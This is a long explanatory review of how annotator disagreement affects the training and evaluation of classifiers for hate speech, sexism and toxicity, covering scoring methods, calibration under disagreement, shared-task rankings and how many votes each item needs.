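The image results may not carry over to language tasks. Disagreement about a blurry picture shows which objects look alike, and that could plausibly help a network with other blurry pictures. But people may disagree about whether a comment is hateful because of their opinions about immigration, and learning from that disagreement would probably do little to help a model recognise a misspelled slur. A direct test would train models on the same posts with hard and soft labels, then compare them on posts from another platform and on deliberately altered posts, with new annotator votes for both sets.

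*On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026) found that training on the variation in labels instead of majority votes made models treat groups of people more equally, but only in certain configurations.

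## How a single correct answer distorts test scores

If a test uses the majority label for the comment about the changed street, a model that answers "not hateful" gets full marks, although one of the three annotators disagrees. If the team scored models by the share of annotators who gave the same answer, "not hateful" would score 67 percent and "hateful" would score 33 percent instead of zero.

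The scoring method can change which model looks better. Suppose annotators agree unanimously on 60 of a test's 100 comments and split two to one on the other 40. Model A gets 10 of the unanimous comments wrong, and model B gets 20 of the split ones wrong.

| | Matches the majority label | Matches a randomly chosen annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect score on majority labels | 100% | 86.7% |
| Model A | 90% | 76.7% |
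| Model B | 80% | 80.0% |

Each of A's mistakes contradicts all three annotators, while each of B's contradicts two and matches the third. Scoring against majority labels counts both kinds of mistake equally. The first row also shows that no model that returns one answer per comment can match more than 86.7 percent of these votes.

Researchers had begun to collect several labels per text and to train models on them. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) made an early, general case for also testing models against those labels, which it called the logical next step.

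### Removing slips from the score

Scoring against raw votes has its own problem, because some votes are slips or passing changes of mind that no model should have to predict. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, try to recover each annotator's primary label, meaning the answer that person would give most often if they labelled the same item many times without remembering their earlier answers. Their method has four steps:

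1. Estimate the flip rate f, the chance that a vote differs from the annotator's primary label. When someone labels an item twice, the two answers differ if exactly one of them is a flip, so the rate of changed answers is r = 2f(1 − f). Solving this gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.
2. Adjust the vote shares. With two classes, an observed share p becomes p* = (p − f) / (1 − 2f), and any negative result becomes 0.
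3. Draw about ten labels for each item from the adjusted shares.
4. Compare the model's single answer with each of these labels, using any standard measure.

Step 2 reverses the effect of flips on the votes. If a share p* of people have the primary label "toxic" and everyone flips at rate f, the share of "toxic" votes will be p*(1 − f) + (1 − p*)f. Setting this equal to p and solving for p* gives the formula.

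Gordon and colleagues applied the method to the Jigsaw dataset, which has 1.8 million online comments with four to ten annotators each. It includes 100,696 repeated labels, but hardly anyone labelled one comment often enough to give a flip rate for that person and comment. The team therefore grouped comments by how their votes split and estimated one rate per group. In the group where 55 to 60 percent of votes were "toxic", people changed their answer 29.1 percent of the time, which makes f 0.176. For a comment with six "toxic" votes out of ten, the adjusted shares are:

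- Toxic: (0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352) = 0.654
- Not toxic: (0.40 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352) = 0.346

A 60/40 split becomes 65/35. Annotators would have changed their answers about 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) if all of them had been undecided about these comments, and never if all of them had been firm. The observed rate of 29.1 percent suggests a mixture of undecided and firm annotators.

The adjustment can also remove real dissent, because it applies one flip rate, f, to a whole group of comments. If f is 0.10, a comment with one "toxic" vote out of ten ends up with none, even if the dissenter would give the same answer every time.

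To check the method, Gordon and colleagues used 2,662 cases in which someone had labelled the same comment at least three times, and took that person's most frequent answer as the primary label. The method closed only 27 percent of the gap between accuracy scored on single votes and true accuracy, and only 36 percent of the same gap in ROC AUC. (ROC AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random toxic example above a random non-toxic one, so guessing scores 0.5.)

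The table shows what happens to an imaginary model that always gives the majority label.

| Task | Majority labels | Raw votes | Flips removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (ROC AUC) | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Credibility of articles (accuracy) | 100% | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages (accuracy) | 100% | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in small pictures (accuracy) | 100% | 90.1% | 91.1% |
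| Meanings of words (accuracy) | 100% | 98.7% | 99.7% |

Gordon and colleagues summarise the toxicity result as a fall from 0.95 to 0.73, but 0.95 is the best published model's score against majority labels, and 0.73 is the imaginary model's adjusted score. They also tested one real model, whose ROC AUC fell similarly, from 0.973 to 0.726. Its recall, the share of "toxic" labels that it caught, fell from 0.83 to 0.50. Even the imaginary model's recall was only 0.49, so about half of all "toxic" judgements were about comments that most annotators did not call toxic.

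They describe the imaginary model's scores as the highest that any classifier could reach. That is true of accuracy but not of ROC AUC, which measures how well a model ranks comments. The imaginary model only answers yes or no, so it treats a comment that 40 percent of people call toxic the same as one that nobody calls toxic. A model that ranked comments by the share of people who call them toxic would score above 0.73.

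### Why an honest 62 percent looks like an error

Disagreement also upsets the usual test of calibration. The standard measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups predictions by the model's confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of items in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose 62 percent of people would call each of 1,000 comments offensive, and a model gives "offensive" a probability of 62 percent every time. With about 100 annotators per comment, nearly every majority label will be "offensive". The model is right about 99 percent of the time with a confidence of 62 percent, so its ECE is about 0.37, even though its probabilities are exactly right. A model that gave "offensive" a probability of 99 percent every time would have an ECE of about 0.

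The size of the penalty depends on how many people voted:

| Annotators per comment | Majority label is "offensive" | ECE of the 62% model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | 0 |
| 3 | 67.7% | 0.06 |
| 9 | 77.4% | 0.15 |
| 101 | about 99% | about 0.37 |

The better the team measures opinion, the worse an accurate model looks.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, demonstrated the problem on about 1,500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI with 100 votes each. They compared the language model RoBERTa with an imaginary model that reproduces the vote shares exactly. They also tried temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence that divides all of a model's scores by one number. They measured the distance between a model's probabilities and the vote shares as half the sum of their absolute differences.

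| | Accuracy | ECE | Average distance from vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa with temperature scaling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Exact vote shares | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |

The model that matches people perfectly has the worst expected calibration error (ECE) of the three. Temperature scaling nearly eliminates RoBERTa's ECE, yet the scaled model still puts an average of 22 percentage points of probability on the wrong labels. Scaling reduces the number of very bad predictions, but also the number of nearly exact ones.

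Baan and colleagues recommend measuring, for each item, the distance between the model's probabilities and the annotators' label shares. They also suggest checking whether the model ranks the labels in the same order as people do and whether its uncertainty matches their disagreement. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) proposes another calibration measure for probabilistic labels. ECE against majority labels is still the right choice for a team that wants to know how often the majority of a same-sized panel would agree with the model, but it is misleading if the team reads the probabilities as shares of opinion.

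### Similar scores, different mistakes

Two models can also get nearly the same score for different reasons. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) studied this for sexism in *What Majority Labels Hide*. They built MuDAS, a dataset of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, from 68 videos on subjects such as marriage, work and women's dress. Three native speakers of each dialect, two men and one woman, labelled all the comments in that dialect using a shared definition of sexism.

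The three annotators agreed on 65.9 percent of comments, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.53. Little of the disagreement seems to come from annotators being inconsistent with themselves. When 96 comments were repeated, annotators gave the same label as before 93.4 percent of the time on average, whereas two different annotators agreed on about 77 percent of comments. The same rough calculation that attributed 23 percent of the disagreement in Abercrombie and colleagues' study to stable differences between annotators gives about 70 percent here. However, the sample is small, and the repeated comments may have been easier than most.

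Bazaid and Zubiaga fine-tuned two Arabic language models, AraBERT and MARBERT, on the majority labels. They compared these encoders with GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, which received only a prompt with the annotators' definition and 24 labelled examples. The ranges in the table cover different models, prompts or test sets.

| | AraBERT and MARBERT | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 on 1,347 test comments | 0.771 and 0.759 | 0.799 |
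| Flagged as sexist when no annotator did | 12–14% | 18–23% |
| Flagged as sexist when all three did | 78–80% | 93% |
| False alarms as a share of errors | 42–58% | 71–86% |

GPT-5.6 Terra's lead over AraBERT is so small that it is statistically clear under some ways of combining repeated runs but not others. The models would still treat users quite differently, because GPT-5.6 Terra flags too much, while the encoders miss about a fifth of the comments that all three annotators considered sexist. Bazaid and Zubiaga call these opposite errors, which slightly overstates the contrast, because the encoders' mistakes are split about evenly between false alarms and misses.

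The models differ more sharply in the kinds of comments they get wrong. A single coder sorted 245 of the errors. Of the 89 comments that only GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged, 35 gave religious or modesty advice, such as a comment that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women, and 22 were neutral debate about gender roles, money or law. Of the 73 sexist comments that only the encoders missed, 21 contained a generalisation about women inside a longer text. Another 20 prescribed or idealised women's roles, such as one that said a wife's duty is to obey and raise children. The coder looked only at errors, so these counts don't show how often each model fails on each kind of comment.

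Disagreement explains some of these errors. The encoders and GPT-5.6 Terra were wrong on 30 to 45 percent of contested comments and on 9 to 23 percent of unanimous ones. Because there are only two labels, every answer counted as wrong on a contested comment matches the outvoted annotator's label. But many errors were on unanimous comments. All three annotators had labelled 23 of the 35 pieces of religious or modesty advice "not sexist", and all three had labelled 35 of the encoders' 73 misses "sexist".

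A single score can also hide which annotators a model agrees with most. Two of the Moroccan annotators labelled a little over half of the test comments sexist, while the third labelled only 35 percent sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the first two on 83 to 85 percent of comments and with the third on 73 percent. The encoders agreed with all three about equally. The higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5.6 Terra shares the first two annotators' views, since any model that often answers "sexist" will agree more with people who do the same.

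Four language models built for Arabic did worse than the encoders. They flagged between 27 and 52 percent of the comments that no annotator considered sexist.

### What soft labels changed in MuDAS

Bazaid and Zubiaga also trained the encoders on soft labels and with a separate head for each annotator. Neither clearly changed macro-F1. To compare the predictions with the votes, they used the Manhattan distance, which for two classes is

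2 × |predicted share of "sexist" votes − actual share|

Soft labels brought predictions closer to the votes on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, and moved them further away on unanimous comments in six of eight. A general loss of confidence would produce this pattern. Suppose a model's probability of "sexist" drops from 0.95 to 0.80 on every comment it flags. The distance between its prediction and the votes then falls from 0.57 to 0.27 on a comment with two "sexist" votes out of three, but rises from 0.10 to 0.40 on a comment with three.

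A model can help choose which comments a person should review only if it is less certain about contested comments than about unanimous ones. None of the models did this well. The best encoder was less certain about a random contested comment than about a random unanimous one 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and about 60 percent for a simple model based on word counts. A separate model trained to predict disagreement, like the one Homayounirad and colleagues built for values, may work better.

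MuDAS can't show whether Saudis, Egyptians and Moroccans judge the same text differently, because each comment was labelled by annotators from only one dialect community. The Egyptian group labelled the fewest comments sexist (34.5 percent, against 42.7 for the Saudi group and 49.2 for the Moroccan group), but it also read different comments. For the same reason, it is unclear why every language model did worst on the Egyptian test set. The mix of sexist and contested comments accounts for little of the difference. The cause could be the comments themselves, the models' knowledge of the dialect, or how readily the three Egyptian annotators labelled a comment sexist. Bazaid and Zubiaga plan to show some comments to annotators from the other two dialects.

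### When the ranking changes

EXIST is a series of competitions in detecting sexism, and its 2023 edition shows how much the scoring method can affect who wins. Six crowd workers of different ages and genders labelled each of 10,034 English and Spanish tweets (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2023, *Overview of EXIST 2023*). Twenty-eight teams entered systems. The organisers scored each system's labels against the majority label and its probabilities against the shares of votes.

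| System | Rank on majority labels | Rank on vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| Mario_3 | 1 | 16 |
| CIC-SDS.KN_2 | 6 | 5 |
| SINAI_3 | 11 | 1 |
| CLassifiers_3 | 18 | 2 |

The Mario team's three entries took the top three places on majority labels and places 14 to 16 on vote shares. Mario_3's cross-entropy was 1.95, against 0.80 for SINAI_3. Confident mistakes raise cross-entropy sharply, so the team's lower ranking on vote shares may reflect probabilities that were too extreme rather than an inability to recognise contested tweets. If so, rescaling the probabilities could have recovered some of the lost places.

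The two tests also covered different tweets. A majority required at least four of the six votes, so for the majority-label test the organisers removed the 269 tweets that split three to three. These made up 13 percent of the 2,076 test tweets and were the ones annotators disagreed on most.

Plaza and colleagues also calculated how well a system would match the vote shares if it always gave the majority label with full confidence. On a scale where exact vote shares score 1 and always choosing the rarer class scores 0, it would get 0.69, so discarding the split lowers the score by almost a third. The best real system got only 0.64, even though it was free to submit probabilities. In 2023, systems still lost more by misjudging tweets than a perfect majority-label system would have lost by ignoring disagreement. The competition still covers disagreement, and according to CLEF's *EXIST* page,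 the 2026 edition extends this work to memes, videos and measurements such as viewers' heart rates.

### Scoring vote shares and individual predictions

A second series of competitions, Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi), has gradually moved away from majority labels. The first edition, in 2021, scored systems both on gold labels and on how well they matched the annotators' votes. In the second edition, *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023) made the match with the votes the main score, arguing that subjective tasks have no single truth.

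For one of that edition's datasets, three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three other people labelled 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration for hate speech. The two groups disagreed completely on some tweets, and each time the immigrants saw hate and the others did not. These three-to-three votes had no majority, and the organisers assigned gold labels to tied items at random. A test against gold labels would therefore have scored models against random labels on the tweets where the targeted group most clearly differed from the other annotators.

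The third edition, which Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe, had two tasks: to predict the vote shares for each item and to predict each annotator's label. The organisers dropped cross-entropy, which has some counterintuitive properties. For example, it becomes infinite if a model rules out an answer that a single person chose. They used these measures instead:

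- For vote shares over categories, the Manhattan distance.
- For vote shares on a rating scale, the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted votes would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. If everyone rates a reply 1 for sarcasm, predicting that everyone says 2 gives a distance of 1, and predicting 6 gives a distance of 5. The Manhattan distance would be 2 in both cases.
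- For individual labels in categories, the share of wrong predictions.
- For individual ratings, the average size of the error as a fraction of the scale. Predicting 4 for someone who answered 2 on a scale from 1 to 6 is an error of 2/5, or 0.4.

Fifteen teams took part. In the table, lower values are better. The constant guess is the most frequent set of vote shares, or the most frequent label, in the training data.

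| Dataset | Annotators | Vote shares: best system | Vote shares: constant guess | Individuals: best system | Individuals: constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony | 506 | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrases | 4 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| NLI | 4 | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

Scores on different datasets aren't directly comparable, but each can be compared with its constant guess. Irony was the hardest dataset. The best system's predicted share of "ironic" votes was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the constant guess. Some of that error was unavoidable because most items had only about five votes. Only one team predicted individual irony labels clearly better than the constant guess.

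The results for paraphrases and NLI look much better, but the top three systems in predicting individual labels used an unusual input, the reasons annotators had written for their labels. Such a reason can easily reveal the label. If the systems also saw the reasons for test items, their scores are weak evidence that they can predict someone's opinion before that person gives it.

The overall winner, Opt-ICL, was a large language model that saw examples of each annotator's earlier labels. These examples greatly improved its results, while demographic information made almost no difference, which agrees with Orlikowski and colleagues' findings. The top three systems all predicted individual labels and derived the vote shares from them. Every annotator in the test sets also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test whether any system could predict new annotators' labels.

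### A moderation system still has to decide

One objection to all these measures is that a platform must either keep or remove a comment, even when only two thirds of annotators would remove it. Gordon and colleagues argue against scoring models on vote shares alone for this reason. A model could predict every split perfectly and still make decisions that many users reject, so they score the decision itself against each person's primary label.

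Having to make one decision doesn't make the majority label the right standard for it, because the best decision also depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the share of people who find a comment hateful, L the harm of leaving up a hateful comment, and R the harm of removing an acceptable one. If the platform treats p as the chance that the comment is hateful, it should remove the comment when

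p > R / (L + R)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which is the majority rule. If leaving up hate is three times as bad, the threshold falls to one quarter, and the platform should remove the comment about the street because one in three annotators found it hateful. If wrongful removal is three times as bad, the threshold rises to three quarters. Majority labels suit only the first case. With vote shares, a team can test a model's decisions at any threshold and see which comments are close enough to the threshold to send to a person.

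Scoring decisions against individual people doesn't protect minorities on its own, because the most popular answer still scores best. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that developers trying to maximise the adjusted scores would gain most by satisfying the largest group. They suggest letting the people affected help decide how much weight each view gets. A team can do this only if it knows who cast each vote.

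The objection is strongest when the platform has a written policy, because labels from trained annotators who apply that policy are a reasonable answer key. Under a disagreement-adjusted score based on personal opinions, a model would lose points for following a policy that some users dislike.

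## How many annotators each item needs

A team that can afford 1,000 labels could collect one vote on each of 1,000 comments or ten votes on each of 100. Suppose it wants to know what share of people, on average, would call a comment on its site hateful. This share varies between comments, and people also differ over the same comment. If every vote comes from a different person, the variance of the team's estimate is

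(K × V_items + V_votes) / T

where K is the number of votes per comment, T is the total number of labels, V_items is the variance of the true shares between comments, and V_votes is the average variance of the votes on one comment. For a fixed budget, only the V_items term grows with K, so one vote per comment gives the most precise average.

The opposite is true if the team wants to know how people split on a particular comment. The table shows the typical error (one standard deviation) for both questions, assuming the true shares are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent.

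| | 1,000 comments, one vote each | 100 comments, ten votes each |
|---|---|---|
| Average share across the site | 1.6 points | 3.2 points |
| Share for one evenly split comment | 50 points | 16 points |

The formula also assumes that new items are free. If each item costs c_item to obtain and each vote costs c_vote, the best number of votes for estimating the average is

K = √[(c_item / c_vote) × (V_votes / V_items)]

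In the example, V_votes is twice V_items. If the items were chatbot conversations that each cost eight times as much as a vote, the best K would be √(8 × 2) = 4.

### Simulated comparisons of two models

Test sets usually serve to compare models, which is harder to analyse with a formula. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated the problem:

1. Draw each item's true vote shares from a distribution that resembles a real dataset.
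2. Draw K human votes from those shares.
3. Draw K answers from model A using the same shares, so that A imitates the annotators perfectly.
4. Draw K answers from model B after blending the shares with random noise, which makes B worse.
5. Test whether A's score beats B's by more than chance would explain.

They repeated this 1,000 times for each design, with budgets of 100 to 50,000 labels and 1 to 500 votes per item. The datasets were DICES, D3CODE, the toxicity comments that Fleisig and colleagues used, and 2,000 tweets about jobs.

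Accuracy here compares the most common human vote with the model's most common answer, while the Manhattan distance compares all the vote shares. Model B's shares were 30 percent noise. The table gives the smallest budget at which each measure detected the difference at the usual 5 percent threshold, and the number of votes per item that worked best at that budget.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Manhattan distance |
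|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 labels, 1 vote per item | 1,000 labels, 120 votes per item |
| DICES | 1,000 labels, 1 vote | 500 labels, 80 votes |
| D3CODE | 2,500 labels, 2 votes | 1,000 labels, 140 votes |
| Job tweets, 5 categories | 250 labels, 1 vote | 250 labels, 40 votes |
| Job tweets, 12 categories | 500 labels, 100 votes | 250 labels, 240 votes |

When models are compared by accuracy, adding items usually helps more than adding answers per item, because majority voting hides the difference between the models. Suppose 70 percent of people would call a comment offensive, and model A gives that answer 70 percent of the time while model B gives it 64 percent of the time. With 101 answers from each model, the majority is "offensive" more than 99 percent of the time for both, so they almost always get the same score. Comparing the shares of answers shows the gap between 70 and 64 percent,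 and more answers make it easier to see.

Korn and Welty (2026) use these results in *Building better AI benchmarks* to recommend labeling more items to measure agreement with the majority, and using more annotators per item, often over ten, to capture the range of opinion. They say about 1,000 labels can be enough if the team divides them well between items and annotators.

The advice about accuracy is sound, but the designs in the right-hand column contain only one to eight items. They work in the simulation because model B has the same kind of flaw on every item, so almost any item reveals it. A real model may fail only on certain comments, such as those containing reclaimed slurs. If 2 percent of comments contain one, a test with eight comments has an 85 percent chance of including none of them.

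Another simulation on the toxicity data, with 2,500 labels, also makes the case for many votes per item look weaker. The table shows how often model A got the better score.

| Votes per item | Items | A wins on accuracy | A wins on Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 10 | 250 | 65% | 77% |
| 100 | 25 | 41% | 82% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

For the Manhattan distance, one vote per item was about as good as 250, and ten was worse than either. (The very low accuracy figures probably include many ties, which are common with so few items.) On the real datasets, confidence intervals for the Manhattan distance were narrowest with one to eight votes per item. More votes widened the interval but also widened the gap between the models, so more votes still did better on the significance test.

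A team can use one random vote per item to find out which of two models better matches people's vote shares. A model's expected cross-entropy on a random person's vote is its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true shares plus the entropy of those shares. The entropy is the same for both models, so the difference in their expected cross-entropy equals the difference in their KL divergence. Because cross-entropy is linear in the label, single votes estimate this difference correctly on average. The team won't learn how closely the better model matches the true shares, or which items divide people.

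### How large the test must be

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) ran similar simulations for ratings on a scale, such as "not toxic" to "extremely toxic". They conclude that five to ten responses per item are too few for many common measures. With 1,000 items, a test based on mean absolute error needed at least 25 annotators per item, or 25,000 labels.

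Here too, the best way to divide the budget depended on the measure. Mean absolute error, which compares the model's average rating with the annotators' average, benefited more from extra votes per item, while the count of items on which A came closer than B benefited more from extra items. If A's error is 0.10 and B's is 0.12, more votes might change A's error to 0.11, but A would still be closer, so the count would stay the same.

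The required budget depends on how much the models differ, and each team chose that difference, so the figures of 1,000 and 25,000 labels are compatible and neither is a general requirement. In a later study using DICES, reducing the noise in model B from 30 to 20 percent raised the number of labels needed to detect it, using accuracy as the metric, from 5,000 to 25,000.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) also corrects a weakness shared by the earlier simulations, which treat every vote as if it came from a new person. Real annotators label many items, and a strict one is strict on all of them. If the rates at which annotators label comments "offensive" typically differ from the population average by 15 percentage points, the average rate of ten annotators will typically be off by 15/√10, or about 5 points.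 Reducing that error requires more annotators, because it stays the same whether the ten label 100 comments or 10,000.

Pandita and colleagues resampled real votes in two ways. The first drew votes separately for each item and ignored who had cast them. The second kept track of annotators across items. For DICES, it drew annotators with all their votes, and for the toxicity data, it drew batches of comments that the same people had labelled. The table shows the smallest budget that detected 20 percent noise.

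| Dataset and measure | Ignoring who voted | Tracking annotators |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy | 25,000 | more than 50,000 |
| DICES, error in vote shares | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Toxicity, error in vote shares | 1,000 | 2,500 |

A team that ignores who voted will therefore tend to overestimate how conclusive its test is. The toxicity budgets may still be too low, because each comment has only five real votes and any simulated sixth vote repeats one of them. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES down to five annotators, its results began to resemble those for toxicity, which suggests that having so few annotators makes the task look easier.

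### How many votes help in training

In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) asked how many votes per item a model needs to learn how people disagree. The data came from ChaosNLI, which has 100 votes on each sentence pair. Kohli trained the language model DeBERTa on soft labels made from random samples of 3 to 100 votes, using the same 2,179 training pairs each time, and tested it on 467 other pairs.

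The table gives the KL divergence from people's vote shares (lower is better) and the correlation between the model's uncertainty and people's disagreement. The percentages are shares of the improvement gained by switching from majority labels to 100-vote soft labels.

| Votes per item | KL divergence | Correlation | Improvement in divergence | Improvement in correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.232 | 0.482 | 0% | 0% |
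| 3 | 0.154 | 0.569 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 0.588 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 0.608 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 0.633 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 0.648 | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 0.652 | 100% | 100% |

Kohli concludes that matching the vote shares takes about 10 annotators per item and ranking items by ambiguity takes about 20 to 50. How closely the shares match depends mostly on the share of the most common answer, which a few votes estimate fairly well. The ranking also depends on the rarer answers, which small samples often miss.

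The same pattern appeared with another language model, RoBERTa, and on 990 DICES conversations. With three votes per conversation, the model got 90 percent of the improvement in divergence but only 62 percent of the improvement in correlation. The exact thresholds could differ for tasks with more labels, such as classifying emotions or values.

Three votes per item can train a model that estimates ambiguity better than the votes themselves do. The entropy of three votes on a sentence pair has a correlation of only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, while a model trained on three votes per pair reached 0.569 on pairs it had never seen. The model can average out some of the sampling error by learning from many similar pairs. With ten votes per pair, the votes do better than the model, at 0.74 against 0.608. A team that needs to know how ambiguous a particular item is should therefore collect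 votes on that item if it can afford ten.

Adding a small amount to each class's vote count before calculating the shares can also reduce the number of votes needed. With three classes, Kohli added a third of a vote to each, so ten votes split 7, 3 and 0 become shares of 67, 30 and 3 percent. This lowered the divergence with ten votes to 0.137, almost the same as with 100, but didn't significantly improve the correlation.

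These results probably make small numbers of votes look slightly too good, because Kohli always used all 100 votes on a separate set of pairs to decide when to stop training. The experiment also has no single-vote condition, and even its majority-label baseline used 100 votes per item. Most importantly, Kohli kept the set of pairs fixed. Going from 3 votes to 10 on 2,179 pairs takes 15,253 extra labels, and Kohli didn't test whether those labels would help more on new pairs.

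### What label smoothing can replace

A team that wants a less overconfident model could also soften its labels without asking anyone else. Label smoothing moves a fixed share α of each target's weight from the gold label to an even spread over all the classes:

target = (1 − α) × gold label + α / number of classes

With three classes and α = 0.3, every target becomes 80 percent for the gold label and 10 percent for each of the others. Kohli compared five amounts of smoothing with soft labels from 100 votes. (The majority-label scores differ slightly from those above because they come from a separate set of runs.)

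| Training target | KL divergence | Correlation with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.05 | 0.199 | 0.489 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.182 | 0.487 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 0.175 | 0.483 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.460 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.5 | 0.201 | 0.446 |
| Soft label, 100 votes | 0.136 | 0.643 |

Smoothing closes more than half of the gap in divergence without any extra annotation, so a lower divergence alone isn't good evidence that a model has learned from its annotators. But smoothing doesn't help the model identify contested items. Its best correlation, 0.489, is practically the same as the 0.487 from plain majority labels, because it treats a pair that everyone agrees on the same as one that splits people evenly.

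Very heavy smoothing (α = 0.5) did slightly better than soft labels on the third of pairs with the most disagreement (a divergence of 0.143 against 0.167), but much worse on the third with the least (0.265 against 0.121). A team whose items are nearly all contested might therefore gain little from soft labels, though it would need several votes per item to know that they are.

Kohli trained on 80 annotators' votes per pair and tested against the other 20 to check that the model hadn't just learned the habits of particular annotators. Training on soft labels still gave a correlation of 0.577, compared with 0.417 for the better of two amounts of smoothing.

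### When one vote per item is better

The best evidence for single annotation comes from machine translation. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. Three translators assessed each translation. The team simulated many smaller studies by sampling from these assessments, then measured how often a repeat study kept the order of every pair of systems that had differed significantly in the original.

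For the same number of ratings, studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. The translators disagreed on individual documents, but much of that disagreement averaged out, as the formula for an average predicts. For English–Chinese, the average rank correlation between two translators was only 0.29 on a single document but 0.85 across all the documents they shared.

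The finding applies to expert annotators and system rankings, and Riley and colleagues warn that it may not carry over to non-experts. A stable ranking can also be wrong. The researchers further recommend giving translators equal workloads and having the same translator assess every system's version of a document. For English–German, keeping the same translator for each document roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations freely, because a harsh translator then affects all the systems equally.

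Theory gives some support to spreading votes across more items when comparing models. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites work by Dorner and Hardt in which, under particular assumptions about comparing two options, labelling new items can be better than relabelling old ones if the budget is large enough.

For training data, Homan and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Lin and colleagues that recommends labeling more items once each. As a compromise, *Clean or Annotate*, by Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), proposes spending most of the budget on single labels, training a model on them, and using the rest of the budget to relabel the items whose labels look most likely to be wrong. This makes sense when each item has a correct answer. On a subjective task, the labels that look wrong will include sincere minority views, so replacing them could make the dataset less representative.

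### The value of a second vote

In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) measured how much each vote helps predict another person's answer. They used three sets of dialogues in which three annotators had labelled the emotion in each turn. They hid one annotator's label and predicted it from none, one or both of the others. The table shows how much each vote raised the probability given to the hidden label, as a geometric average.

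| Dataset | From no votes to one | From one vote to two |
|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 79% | 25% |
| M3ED | 78% | 20% |
| EmoWOZ | 20% | 7% |

A second vote on the same turn helped, but much less than the first. The first vote's benefit is somewhat inflated because the predictions used only the other annotators' labels and not the words of the dialogue, so without any votes the method had no information about the turn. A model that also used the text could make a reasonable guess without any votes, so the first vote would probably add less.

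Wen and colleagues also compared spreading a budget evenly across turns with putting three votes on some turns and none on the others. Spreading was better in all 15 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. However, the task was to predict how people would label the next turn in the dialogue, and the score included turns that had received no votes. An ordinary dataset leaves out comments without votes. The experiment is therefore good evidence against leaving half a conversation unlabelled, but weak evidence about whether 1,000 comments with one vote each are better than 100 with ten.

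Collecting extra votes on the items where they seem most useful had mixed results. A model that predicted how useful each vote would be beat spreading votes evenly across items on IEMOCAP and M3ED at every budget. It did worse than even spreading on EmoWOZ, where the available features were weak predictors of which turns needed more votes. Simple rules based on a model's uncertainty had no consistent advantage.

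Some evidence favours collecting more labels on fewer items. Kohli cites a 2021 comparison by Zhang and colleagues between one label on each of 10,000 items and ten labels on each of 1,000. Zhang and colleagues found that giving many labels to a small share of the training items improved results, even though the budget then covered fewer items. This is compatible with the translation study because the two studies had different goals. Riley and colleagues wanted an average over many documents, while Zhang and colleagues wanted a model to learn how people interpret ambiguous text. A model can't learn from single labels which texts are ambiguous.

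### Matching the design to the question

Most of the apparent conflicts between these studies disappear once their aims are separated:

| Aim | Design that the evidence favours |
|---|---|
| Estimate an average or rank systems | One vote on as many items as possible |
| Compare models by accuracy | Many items with one or two votes |
| Train a model to match vote shares | About 10 votes per item, if the items are fixed |
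| Train a model to recognise contested items | About 20 to 50 votes per item |
| Measure opinion on a particular item | At least 20 votes, for a typical error of up to 11 points |
| Compare groups of annotators | Many people from each group, all labelling the same items |

With one vote per item, accuracy measures agreement with a randomly chosen annotator, not with the majority. A team that needs the majority's answer on each test item has to collect more votes.

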